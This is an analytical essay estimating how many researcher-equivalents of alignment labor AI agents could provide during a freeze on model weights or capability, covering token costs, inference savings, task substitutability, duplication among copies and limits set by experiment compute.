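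Even this table is too optimistic for an early freeze, because it counts every copy as a complete researcher. Until AI research is fully automated, some of the work still needs people, as it does with current models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* explains that this means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that Anthropic measured. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized a METR investigation of the company by saying that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

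### The cost of a researcher-year

Token prices can be used to estimate what this labor would cost. If a leading model costs $20 per million output tokens, ten copies that each write 50 tokens a second all year would produce 15.8 billion tokens for about $315,000. If Finnveden's exchange rate is right, they would do 15 researcher-years of work, at about $21,000 each. Each researcher-year would cost $2,100 at 10 tokens per researcher-second and $210,000 at 1,000. All of these costs would fall if token prices fell.

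The $21,000 figure looks very cheap for a year of skilled research partly because it covers only the text that the model writes. Agents also read code, papers, test results and their own notes, and developers charge for this input too. Experiments and human review cost extra.

Failed attempts also raise the cost. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a developer pays for every attempt, and each attempt has the same chance of success, a completed task costs nearly three times as much as a single attempt. This alone raises the cost of a researcher-year from $21,000 to $60,000. The true increase may be larger, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same tasks, and retrying doesn't help much with a task the model can't do.

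In an alignment project at Anthropic, agents worked for a total of 800 hours on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic puts the computing cost at roughly $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of an agent's work, compared with $3.60 per hour of one copy's output in the example above. The agents outperformed two people who had spent about a week on the problem. If they had only matched those people, the work would have cost $9,000 per researcher-week, more than 20 times the rate implied by $21,000 a year.

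OpenAI's spending leads to an even higher estimate. In October 2026, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that each researcher had about 5.7 agent-workdays per day, where an agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work. That comes to roughly $420 per agent-workday, or $53 an hour.

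OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team of 60 with agents is as good as a team of 100 without them, the agents add two-thirds of a researcher for each person. On this valuation, AI work equal to one researcher-day takes about 8.5 agent-workdays and costs $3,600. Finnveden's assumptions imply two agent-workdays and $58 for the same amount of work.

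The gap is a factor of about 60. A factor of about 4 comes from agents doing less per hour, and the remaining factor of about 15 comes from agents costing more per hour than a copy that only writes 50 tokens a second. Over the year Finnveden uses, which has eight-hour days and no holidays, the cost is $1.3 million per researcher-equivalent.

This is a crude estimate and could be too high. The survey measured opinions, and some researchers may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. People are also less careful with tokens they don't pay for, and a developer's own cost is lower than its list price. But the estimate could also be too low. The heaviest tenth of users consumed at least $23,000 a day, so average spending must be well above the median.

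During a freeze, chips would matter more than money. At $20 per million tokens, the 460,000 copies in Finnveden's example would cost $14.5 billion a year. The same sum would pay for about 31,000 agents at $53 an hour, worth about 11,000 researchers at OpenAI's valuation. If list prices are a reasonable guide to how many chips each kind of work uses, 11,000 is a better estimate for 2026 models than 690,000.

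### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

Companies already use this kind of labor on a large scale. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. If each were like one of Finnveden's copies, they would form 3,000 teams and do the work of 45,000 researchers. At the 8.5 agent-workdays that OpenAI's survey implies, they would do the work of about 10,500.

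The lower number fits Anthropic's observations better. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that agents in Anthropic's research organizations worked 19 hours for every human hour in August. If an hour of an agent's time were worth half an hour of a researcher's, as Finnveden's assumptions imply, each research team would have more than ten times the labor it would have without AI. But when Anthropic polled 130 research employees in March, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much as they would without AI, and the company thinks this was somewhat too high.

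The dates are five months apart, and agents became better and more numerous in between. Still, if employees had gained three extra researchers' worth of output from 19 agent-hours, each researcher-hour would have taken about six agent-hours, which is reasonably close to the 8.5 from OpenAI.

Even a fourfold gain is controversial. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research argues that a gain that large would be a reason to expect powerful AI much sooner. Redwood guesses that making every researcher about five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. In November, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in a year. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers believed AI itself was much of the reason.

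Together, these two estimates would make a large labor gain plausible by the autumn, but the more than tenfold gain that Finnveden's rate implies would be unlikely. METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, so it may not carry over to the vaguer parts of alignment.

The number of agents is an even poorer measure of research when people can't keep up with them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck and finds that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. The number of agents can also rise very fast without a similar rise in results. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI did less work than people in June and 3.1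 times as much by August.

Much of the extra alignment labor in a freeze could come from agents that already exist. In a sample week in July, about 12% of the computing Anthropic used for AI-run research went to safety. If agents are distributed in the same way, about 3,600 of the 30,000 were working on safety. Moving all 30,000 to safety would multiply safety labor by about eight without any new chips. The real increase would be somewhat smaller, because the 12% excludes work that helps safety and capability equally, which Anthropic counts as capability work.

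For models like those of late 2026, estimates based on actual use come to about ten thousand researcher-equivalents at a large developer. Estimates in the hundreds of thousands require either a much better exchange rate or much better models.

| Estimate | Researcher-equivalents | The assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Finnveden, as published | 225,000 (15,000 at 15 times human pace) | 100 tokens replace a researcher-second |
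| Finnveden, with the head count corrected | 690,000 (46,000 at 15 times) | The same |
| The same chips at 10 tokens | 6.9 million | The model wastes almost no text |
| The same chips at 1,000 tokens | 69,000 | The model can still do every part of the work |
| The same chips, using OpenAI's spending and survey | 11,000 | List prices reflect chip use, and staff judge the value of agents correctly |
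| Greenblatt, at full automation | 1 million (20,000 at 50 times) | Each copy matches the 10th-best human AI researcher |
| Greenblatt's rule, one step earlier | 270,000 (6,700 at 40 times) | Research still needs almost no people |
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents at Finnveden's rate | 45,000 | An hour of an agent's work equals half a researcher-hour |
| Anthropic's 30,000 agents at the rate from OpenAI's survey | 10,500 | Agents at the two companies are equally useful |
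| 1,000 people who hand over nine-tenths of their work | At most 9,000 extra | AI cannot do the last tenth, and researchers cannot avoid it |

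## How much cheaper and faster can the same capability be run?

The estimate of about ten thousand researcher-equivalents depends on the cost of running a 2026 model. If the same work became ten times cheaper during a freeze, the same chips could do ten times as much of it. By some measures, prices have been falling about tenfold a year, but mostly because developers released new models, which a freeze might forbid.

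### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI tracked the fall in the price per token of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold each year. For other scores the yearly fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last. The figures cover April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's review of its 2025 work.

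A model with cheaper tokens can still cost more to run if it uses many more of them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. Among the models that offered the best score for their price, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics. The paper has only 13 data points for software engineering, too few to rule out the possibility that the cost did not fall.

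They give three reasons for finding a slower fall in prices than Epoch did: reasoning models write more tokens, Epoch's data include the early days of the market, and their own data cover almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The rate also depends heavily on the score. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 each year, compared with only 1.7 for the lowest band.

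*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 list prices from across the market, not just those of the cheapest models at each capability level, and adjusts statistically for each model's capability. It estimates that the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Other reasonable ways of measuring capability give a fall of 29% to 59% a year. Prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a similar pace without adjusting for capability, with token prices halving every 1.10 years among economy models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier.

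Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which matters more to anyone paying for research. One version of that index falls and two rise, but none of the changes is distinguishable from zero. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month, so the November version of the paper withdraws the August version's per-task result. Zhu's data also can't be used to test Epoch AI's newer estimate that AI is getting 13 times cheaper a year. That estimate follows the cheapest combination of model, thinking setting and token budget that reaches a given level, and Zhu has task prices for only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

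| What the measure follows | Period | Times cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9 to 900 |
| Cheapest way to reach a given level (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Price of a whole benchmark at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | April 2024 to November 2025 | About 5 to 10 |
| Price per token within the economy and middle tiers (Du) | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 and 1.6 |
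| Price per token at constant capability, whole market (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |
| Price per token of the same model (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07 |

The bottom row, which is the relevant one for a freeze on weights, shows that the price of an existing model fell only about 7% a year. Zhu attributes the steep falls to a few months in which cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

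However, a developer that halves the cost of running a model can leave its list price unchanged and keep the difference. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers rarely change the price of a proprietary model after release. The true saving on unchanged weights is therefore probably well above 7%, but we can't determine from prices how far above.

Gundlach and colleagues find, however, that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, as setting new records required bigger models and longer reasoning. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that this cost burden will persist, because reinforcement learning mainly helps models use longer outputs well. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) counters that the cost of any given level of capability falls fast.

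Redwood Research thinks the bills for running AI models have grown because the models are doing larger tasks. A frontier model completes tasks at its 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as models improved. Freezing frontier capability would therefore mostly remove this source of rising bills.

### Savings that leave the weights alone

The simplest way to save money is to use better chips. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. Running agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Accounting for these, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth from selling more chips, so they overstate how much each chip improved.

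Developers can also save by batching, which means running many copies of the model on one machine in step. To produce a token, a machine must read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. With batching, it reads the weights once and uses them for every copy. But each copy has its own cache, a store of intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and the machine must read every cache separately.

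Suppose a machine can read *W* gigabytes a second, the weights take up *M* gigabytes, and each of *B* copies has a cache of *c* gigabytes. Giving every copy its next token takes (*M* + *Bc*)/*W* seconds. Each copy's speed *v*, in tokens a second, is the inverse of that, and the machine's total output is

$$Bv = \frac{W - Mv}{c}$$

Total output therefore falls in a straight line as the copies get faster. For a made-up machine with *W* = 20,000, *M* = 200 and *c* = 1:

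| Copies on the machine | Tokens a second for each copy | Tokens a second in total | Relative cost of a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 25 | 15,000 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 80 | 4,000 | 3.75 |

Engineers call this the trade between throughput (total output) and latency (how long one copy takes). Copies at 80 tokens a second work 3.2 times as fast as copies at 25, but each token costs 3.75 times as much. No copy on this machine can exceed 100 tokens a second, because reading the weights takes a hundredth of a second per token. To go faster, the developer has to spread the weights over more chips, which adds time for the chips to exchange results. Paying for speed makes sense when each step of a project depends on the last, but slow copies are better value if the work divides easily.

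Caching also saves a lot of money because research agents keep rereading the same files and notes. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding agents at list prices for the model Kimi K3. At low thinking effort, about 90% of the tokens were cached input, which is very cheap. Output was only 3.6% of the tokens but 54% of the bill. Halving the output price would therefore cut the bill by about 27%, so the cost of a task can fall by much less than the price of one kind of token.

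A developer can also lower the model's numerical precision. Rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory the weights take up, and rounding the caches the same way halves theirs. In the example, *M* falls to 100 and *c* to 0.5. At 50 tokens a second, the machine could then run 600 copies instead of 200, provided it could do the arithmetic fast enough. Rounding can slightly change a model's behavior, so the developer would need to repeat the safety tests.

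Finally, a small model can draft text for a large one to check, a method called speculative decoding. A large model needs one pass to write each token, but it can check several proposed tokens in a single pass. The process works like this:

1. The small model writes *k* tokens.
2. The large model calculates the probability it would have given to each of them.
3. The system goes through the draft in order. If the large model gives a token probability *p* and the small one gave it *q*, the system keeps the token with probability *p*/*q*, or always if *p* is larger.
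4. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement from the tokens that the small model had underrated. If it keeps the whole draft, the large model adds one more token.

This rule gives every possible text exactly the probability it would have had if the large model had written alone. If the system keeps each token with probability *a*, independently of the others, one pass of the large model yields on average

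$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one. If each drafted token takes 5% as long as a pass of the large model, the copy runs about 2.8 times as fast. The gain shrinks on a machine with so many copies that arithmetic, not memory, is the limit.

A freeze on weights could allow all of these savings with small adjustments. New chips, batching and caching don't change the weight file. Drafting needs a small model that existed before the freeze, or an exemption to train one. Rounding the weights changes the file's fingerprint, but inspectors could round the registered file in the same way and check that the result matches the file in use.

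### Savings that need a new model

Distillation goes further because it reduces the number of weights. A small model learns to match the probabilities that a large model gives to every possible next token. These carry much more information than the one token that came next in a text, which is all a model learns from in ordinary pretraining. If the large model gives "car" 60%, "truck" 30% and "banana" almost nothing, the small one learns from all three numbers. Developers can instead train the small model on text that the large one wrote, such as its solutions to research problems.

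A rough calculation shows how much of a freeze distillation would take up. Suppose the original model has *N* weights and was trained on *D* tokens, and a small model with *N*/10 weights learns from the same amount of text. Running the original over the text takes 2*ND* operations, and training the small model takes 6 × (*N*/10) × *D* = 0.6*ND*. The total of 2.6*ND* is 43% of the 6*ND* used to train the original. If that training took 100 days, distillation would occupy the same chips for 43 days. A 180-day freeze would then leave 137 days to run ten times as many copies, which would provide 7.6 times as much labor as running the original throughout.

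The weak point is the assumption that the small model would be just as good. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites a less encouraging estimate, in which making a model ten times cheaper to run takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute, whether by distillation or by training a small model on far more text than usual. At that rate, training an equally capable replacement for a frontier model would far exceed any cap on training runs. A developer might do better to distill only the skills that a particular alignment project needs and let the small model be worse at everything else.

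Better training algorithms are harder to handle under a freeze. If a new method reaches the same capability with a third of the compute, the developer can train an equally capable model that is smaller and cheaper to run, or use the full amount of compute to train a stronger one. Inspecting the method can't reveal which the developer intends, so a freeze that permits such methods for their savings has to require testing each new model before anyone uses it.

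To estimate how fast such methods improve, Gundlach and colleagues look at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After removing the fall in hardware prices, they find that the cost of a given score still drops about threefold a year. That figure combines all other improvements, including those in serving, distillation and training methods. If weights were frozen, only the serving improvements would continue to lower costs, and nobody has measured how much of the drop they account for.

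Tadepalli combines this result with three others to estimate 2.5-fold a year, although the four estimates range from 1.09-fold to 3.2-fold. The lowest comes from an experiment in which researchers retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. Most of the gains from 2012 to 2023 came from changes whose benefit grows with the scale of training. If a freeze holds that scale constant, efficiency may improve more slowly than in the past.

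### Greenblatt's trade-off at fixed quality

Developers normally use some of the gains from better methods to improve quality. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gives a rule that ten times the effective compute yields 3 times the copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold better rank, which he describes as one possible split. Developers could split the gains differently by training several models of different sizes, and some work benefits more from extra copies than from extra intelligence.

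Greenblatt also expresses the gain in quality as about 1.2 standard deviations, with very large error bars. In a profession of two million people, moving from three to four standard deviations above the median takes someone from rank 2,700 to rank 63. A freeze would forbid such a gain. If the developer simply gave up the gain, it would have 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 times the labor.

The developer could probably get more labor by running more copies in place of the quality it gives up. Greenblatt's estimate comes partly from the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which suggest that a gain of one standard deviation takes a roughly tenfold larger training run. The developer could therefore keep quality fixed and train with a tenth of the compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model would have about 3.2 times fewer weights, so the same chips could run 3.2 times as many copies. Total labor would be 3.75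 × 3.2 = 12 times the original.

That is a lot of labor, but at Tadepalli's rate of 2.5-fold a year, a 12-fold gain in efficiency would take about 2.7 years. The gain also depends on new training runs, so a developer under a freeze on weights would get none of it.

### When the remaining human work becomes the limit

Cheaper AI labor is useful only while the copies have enough to do. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, models this by dividing AI research into a share α of tasks that AI can do and a remainder that only people can do. In the model, efficiency is how much a unit of compute achieves on the tasks AI can do. This includes doing the same task better, which a freeze based on test scores might treat as a rise in capability.

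The model applies equally well to alignment research. Let *L* be the number of human researchers and *X* the AI labor available, in researcher-equivalents on the tasks AI can do. If AI labor is plentiful, meaning that α is below *X*/(*L* + *X*), then people do only the human tasks and research output is

$$R = \left[\alpha\left(\frac{\alpha}{X}\right)^{s} + (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{L}\right)^{s}\right]^{-1/s}, \qquad s = \frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}$$

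The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily more of one kind of task can make up for less of another. At 0 it can't at all, as with car bodies and engines. If AI labor is scarcer than this, people help with the AI tasks too, and output is just *L* + *X*. However large *X* becomes, output can't exceed

$$\frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and a freeze holds that share fixed. The table gives research output as a multiple of what the people would produce alone:

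| AI labor per unit of human labor | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.61 | Output at σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 32 | 54 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 52 | 226 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 62 | About 13,000 |

At the middle value of σ, the first tenfold increase in AI labor, from 10 to 100, roughly triples output. The next tenfold increase adds only 60%, and all further increases together add less than 20%. At σ = 0, human labor already limits output when AI labor is four times as large, so later efficiency gains add nothing.

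Nobody has measured σ for research. Tadepalli borrows 0.61 from a model of how AI affects the whole economy. The ceiling ranges from 5 to about 13,000 across the values of σ that Tadepalli considers plausible, so this model can't predict how much a very large AI workforce would achieve. It is more informative at the low end of the table, where an AI workforce ten times the size of the human one multiplies output by between 5 and 10.

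If σ is 0.61 and efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, efficiency gains would still raise the output of a field that started there from 9.9 times the human level to about 18 times after one year and 27 times after two. These figures don't account for experiment compute, which is not in the model, or for duplicated work among copies.

The model can also be used to estimate how much research output is lost under a freeze. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people, which would shrink the human share of the work from 20% to 8%. If AI labor is 10 times human labor, that doubling would raise output only from 9.9 to 11. At 100 times, it would raise output from 32 to 78. The more AI labor a developer has, the more alignment research it loses by keeping its models from taking on new kinds of work.

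Tadepalli's main concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even with fixed compute and no more human researchers. In the model, this happens only if efficiency and the share of automated tasks both grow fast enough, which they do in 49% of simulations. Of the two, efficiency is usually closer to growing too slowly. Tadepalli therefore suggests that regulators who want to slow AI progress could restrict efficiency before capability, and calculates that, at the central estimate, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would be enough to prevent the explosion.

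Restricting efficiency gains would undermine a plan to scale up alignment labor, because they are the main way to get more labor from the same chips. Judging by the model, a capability freeze could limit progress instead. As long as AI can't take over more tasks, the need for human work slows progress, however cheap the copies become. But this protection would end with the freeze, and developers would then resume capability research with a much larger AI workforce than they had when they stopped.

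## Does doubling the copies double the research?

Doubling the copies probably doesn't double the research, even if people can keep up with the results. Copies duplicate each other's work, and a developer's supply of chips for experiments can limit its research long before the number of copies proposing experiments does.

### Paying for the same idea twice

Growth economists describe duplication with an exponent, λ, which determines how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel:

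$$\text{progress multiplier} = (\text{labor multiplier})^{\lambda}$$

If λ is 1, doubling the labor doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, the rate less than doubles because some researchers do work that somebody else has already done or is about to do, an effect Tadepalli calls stepping on toes.

| Increase in parallel labor | λ = 1 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
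| 10 times | 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 126 | 32 | 8 |

Suppose a field of 1,000 people added the 10,000 researcher-equivalents that a large developer might supply in late 2026. Labor would rise 11-fold, but progress would speed up only 3.3-fold at λ = 0.5 and 2.1-fold at λ = 0.3. Doubling the AI labor to 20,000 would then speed up progress by another 38% or 21%, respectively.

Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI model. The lowest value people use in arguments about automated AI research is about 0.4, which seems to come from studies of software engineering. Copies that share weights differ from one another much less than human engineers do, so even 0.3 may not be too pessimistic.

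Extra speed doesn't cause duplication in the way that extra copies do, so progress is roughly proportional to speed × copies^λ. This affects the choice between many slow copies and a few fast ones. For the made-up machine in the section on costs, the table shows the progress from each choice, relative to the slowest copies:

| Copies | Tokens a second for each | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
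| 600 | 25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 50 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 1.44 |
| 50 | 80 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 1.52 |

At λ = 0.3, the developer does best with the 50 fast copies, even though they write barely a quarter as much text as the 600 slow ones. This assumes the copies don't spend their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### How alike the copies are

The best-known evidence of repetition is from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which a model generated 4,000 research ideas on each topic. Only 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, meaning not very similar to an earlier idea. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the number of distinct ideas leveled off. This plateau is worse than a low λ, because under a power law the number would keep growing.

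That model is now old. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Ulrich, 2026) finds that newer models give more varied ideas for consumer products, though still less varied than people's. Variety rose almost to the human level with techniques such as pooling ideas from several vendors' models and assigning the models different personas. A freeze would allow both.

Research ideas may be harder to diversify. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measures how widely ideas spread within a research area, and scores human papers at 0.599 and AI ideas at 0.554. Comparing ideas across different models gives 0.570, so mixing models closes only about a third of the gap. The AI score is only 7.5% below the human one, but the measure doesn't show how many of the ideas are near-copies. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) also finds that AI ideas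 cover a narrower range. It gave models the titles and abstracts of a few related papers and compared their ideas with the one human researchers had pursued next.

Agents also converge once they start working. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent several days improving a model through post-training. Within the first hour, each chose the same public dataset as its main source, without testing it against another. The agents looked at 43 of the 447 available datasets. At hour 36, one agent noticed that all of the team's fine-tuned models depended on that dataset and started a new line of models from other data. The attempt failed, and by the fourth day all four agents were refining variants of a single model.

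Agents that share notes can still duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that were rebuilding a piece of software and could read each other's notes. They built two features twice within 13 minutes. With the first feature, neither agent could yet see what the other was doing. With the second, one had announced its plan, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the right note. The software that ran the agents recorded both duplicates as improvements, because it compared each one with the starting point of the agent that built it. A developer that counted improvements would therefore overestimate how much its copies had achieved.

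Copies can repeat people's work too. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents worked on questions from AI papers that had not yet come out. The researchers who wrote those papers said the agents' hypotheses resembled their own first approaches. The ideas were reasonable, but they would add little to a field where those researchers already work.

### Trammell's ceiling

A power law has no upper limit, even when λ is low. Tadepalli objects to a similar feature of the standard growth model, which treats researchers as interchangeable. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

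Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a limit at any given time to how much adding researchers can speed up research. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, contrasts research with ordinary production. If a company doubles its factories, workers and materials, it can at least make twice as many of the same goods. If it doubles its research teams, they may write the same paper twice, and the second paper is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the problem into different useful tasks, have people or AIs do them at the same time and combine the results.

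Trammell gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory more productive. No matter how many engineers join the team, they won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator of the production line would let them run many tests at once, but they would need to have one first.

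He calls tools like this parallelization technology and says that the research effort a project can use is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together:

$$\text{useful effort} = \min(\text{researchers}, \text{parallelization ceiling})$$

In this model, if the tools of the day can keep 5,000 researchers usefully busy, another 5,000 achieve nothing until the tools improve.

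He is mainly interested in whether automated AI research would lead to explosive progress. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises even more slowly, automation may lead to a faster but steady rate of growth.

A developer that moves its chips to alignment research during a freeze could have several times as many copies at work within days, but would probably need much longer to build the tools to coordinate them. A short freeze could therefore end while much of the labor was still being wasted.

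AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies start with everything the others know, and they can exchange code and experiment logs without months of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But sharing so much may also make them more alike. He suggests a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr. He thinks fine-tuning and models that keep learning could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but a freeze on weights would rule out both.

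### Ten teams of ten

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, using 12 tasks that included speeding up programs for AI chips, formal mathematics and developing a browser exploit. Each agent ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, and had 12 hours to submit any number of solutions to an automatic scorer.

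The researchers compared three ways to use up to 100 agents. In the first, the agents worked alone and the researchers kept the best result. In the second, all the agents formed one team with a shared forum. In the third, the agents split into separate teams of ten, each with its own forum, and the researchers kept the best team's result.

Adding more lone agents soon brought little improvement. Fifty of them achieved between 81% and 100% of the improvement that a hundred did. With ten agents, one team scored 10% higher on average than the best of ten lone agents. With a hundred, the best of ten teams scored 27% higher than the best lone agent. The difference was largest on a hard task in formal mathematics, where the best of a hundred lone agents scored 19 out of 100 and the best team scored 55.

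The experiment covered only four tasks, but a team of 100 scored below a team of 64 on all of them. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%.

Wang and colleagues explain this with some simple statistics. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts scores on average

$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where *a* depends only on *N*. It is 1.54 for ten attempts, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, so it grows very slowly. On a task that involved classifying items in a network, a lone agent averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The formula then gives the following:

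| Agents | How they work | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Alone | 70.3 |
| 10 | One team | 79.0 |
| 100 | Alone | 81.7 |
| 200 | Alone | 84.5 |
| 1,000 | Alone | 90.3 |
| 100 | Ten teams of ten | 92.1 |

Doubling the number of lone agents from 100 to 200 adds less than three points. If the bell curve holds that far out, even a thousand lone agents do slightly worse than a hundred agents in teams. One big team gets no benefit from luck because it makes only one attempt. Ten teams get most of that benefit because they make ten separate attempts, and their average result is much higher than a lone agent's.

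The formula is only a rough guide. It predicts that teams will do 12.7% better than lone agents on this task, but they did 17% better. It correctly predicts which arrangement does better on nine of the 12 tasks.

The agents seem to share mostly news of what worked. They posted their attempts and scores in the forum, with short tags for successes and failures. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This copying spreads a good idea quickly in a small team, but in a large one it means that a hundred agents soon pursue the same approach.

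Adding a manager didn't fix the problem. When the researchers had one agent assign the work and collect reports, the teams did worse than both ordinary teams and lone agents on all three tasks compared. Workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. *Stateless Language Agents* instead recommends an adviser that assigns work, because shared notes alone did not stop duplication. Both could be right if the adviser assigns work quickly and doesn't block other communication.

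Running agents for longer helped even less than adding copies that worked alone. On the classification task, agents averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working as a team for six hours each, at the same total cost, scored 5.4 points higher than one. A full day of an agent's work may therefore be worth much less than three times its first eight hours, which would lower labor estimates that count all 24 hours equally.

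The best way to use ten thousand copies is probably to split them into many small teams working on different problems. A developer could put several teams on an important problem, keep them apart while they look for approaches, and let them compare results later. Running thousands of copies on one question and choosing the best answer would waste most of them.

These results call for caution, partly because a 27% higher score is not the same as 27% more research. Each task had only about ten runs with a team of ten, and one to five runs with each larger team size. The forum's index showed teams of 64 and 100 only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have made those teams more productive. Most importantly, a scorer picked the winner, and much of alignment has no such scorer. A hundred results are far less useful if nobody can tell which one is best.

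### Waiting for experiments

Even copies with plenty of different ideas need chips to test them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaces each employee with 30 AI copies, each as skilled as the employee and 30 times as fast, which multiplies its labor by 900. The company gets enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments and training grows only as fast as usual.

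The researchers estimated how quickly the company would achieve a given number of years' worth of normal progress:

| Researcher | Normal progress | Time needed with 900 times the labor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
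| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

Forethought summarizes this as a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. A single exponent that accounted for it would be between 0.10 and 0.44. Most of the researchers blamed how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

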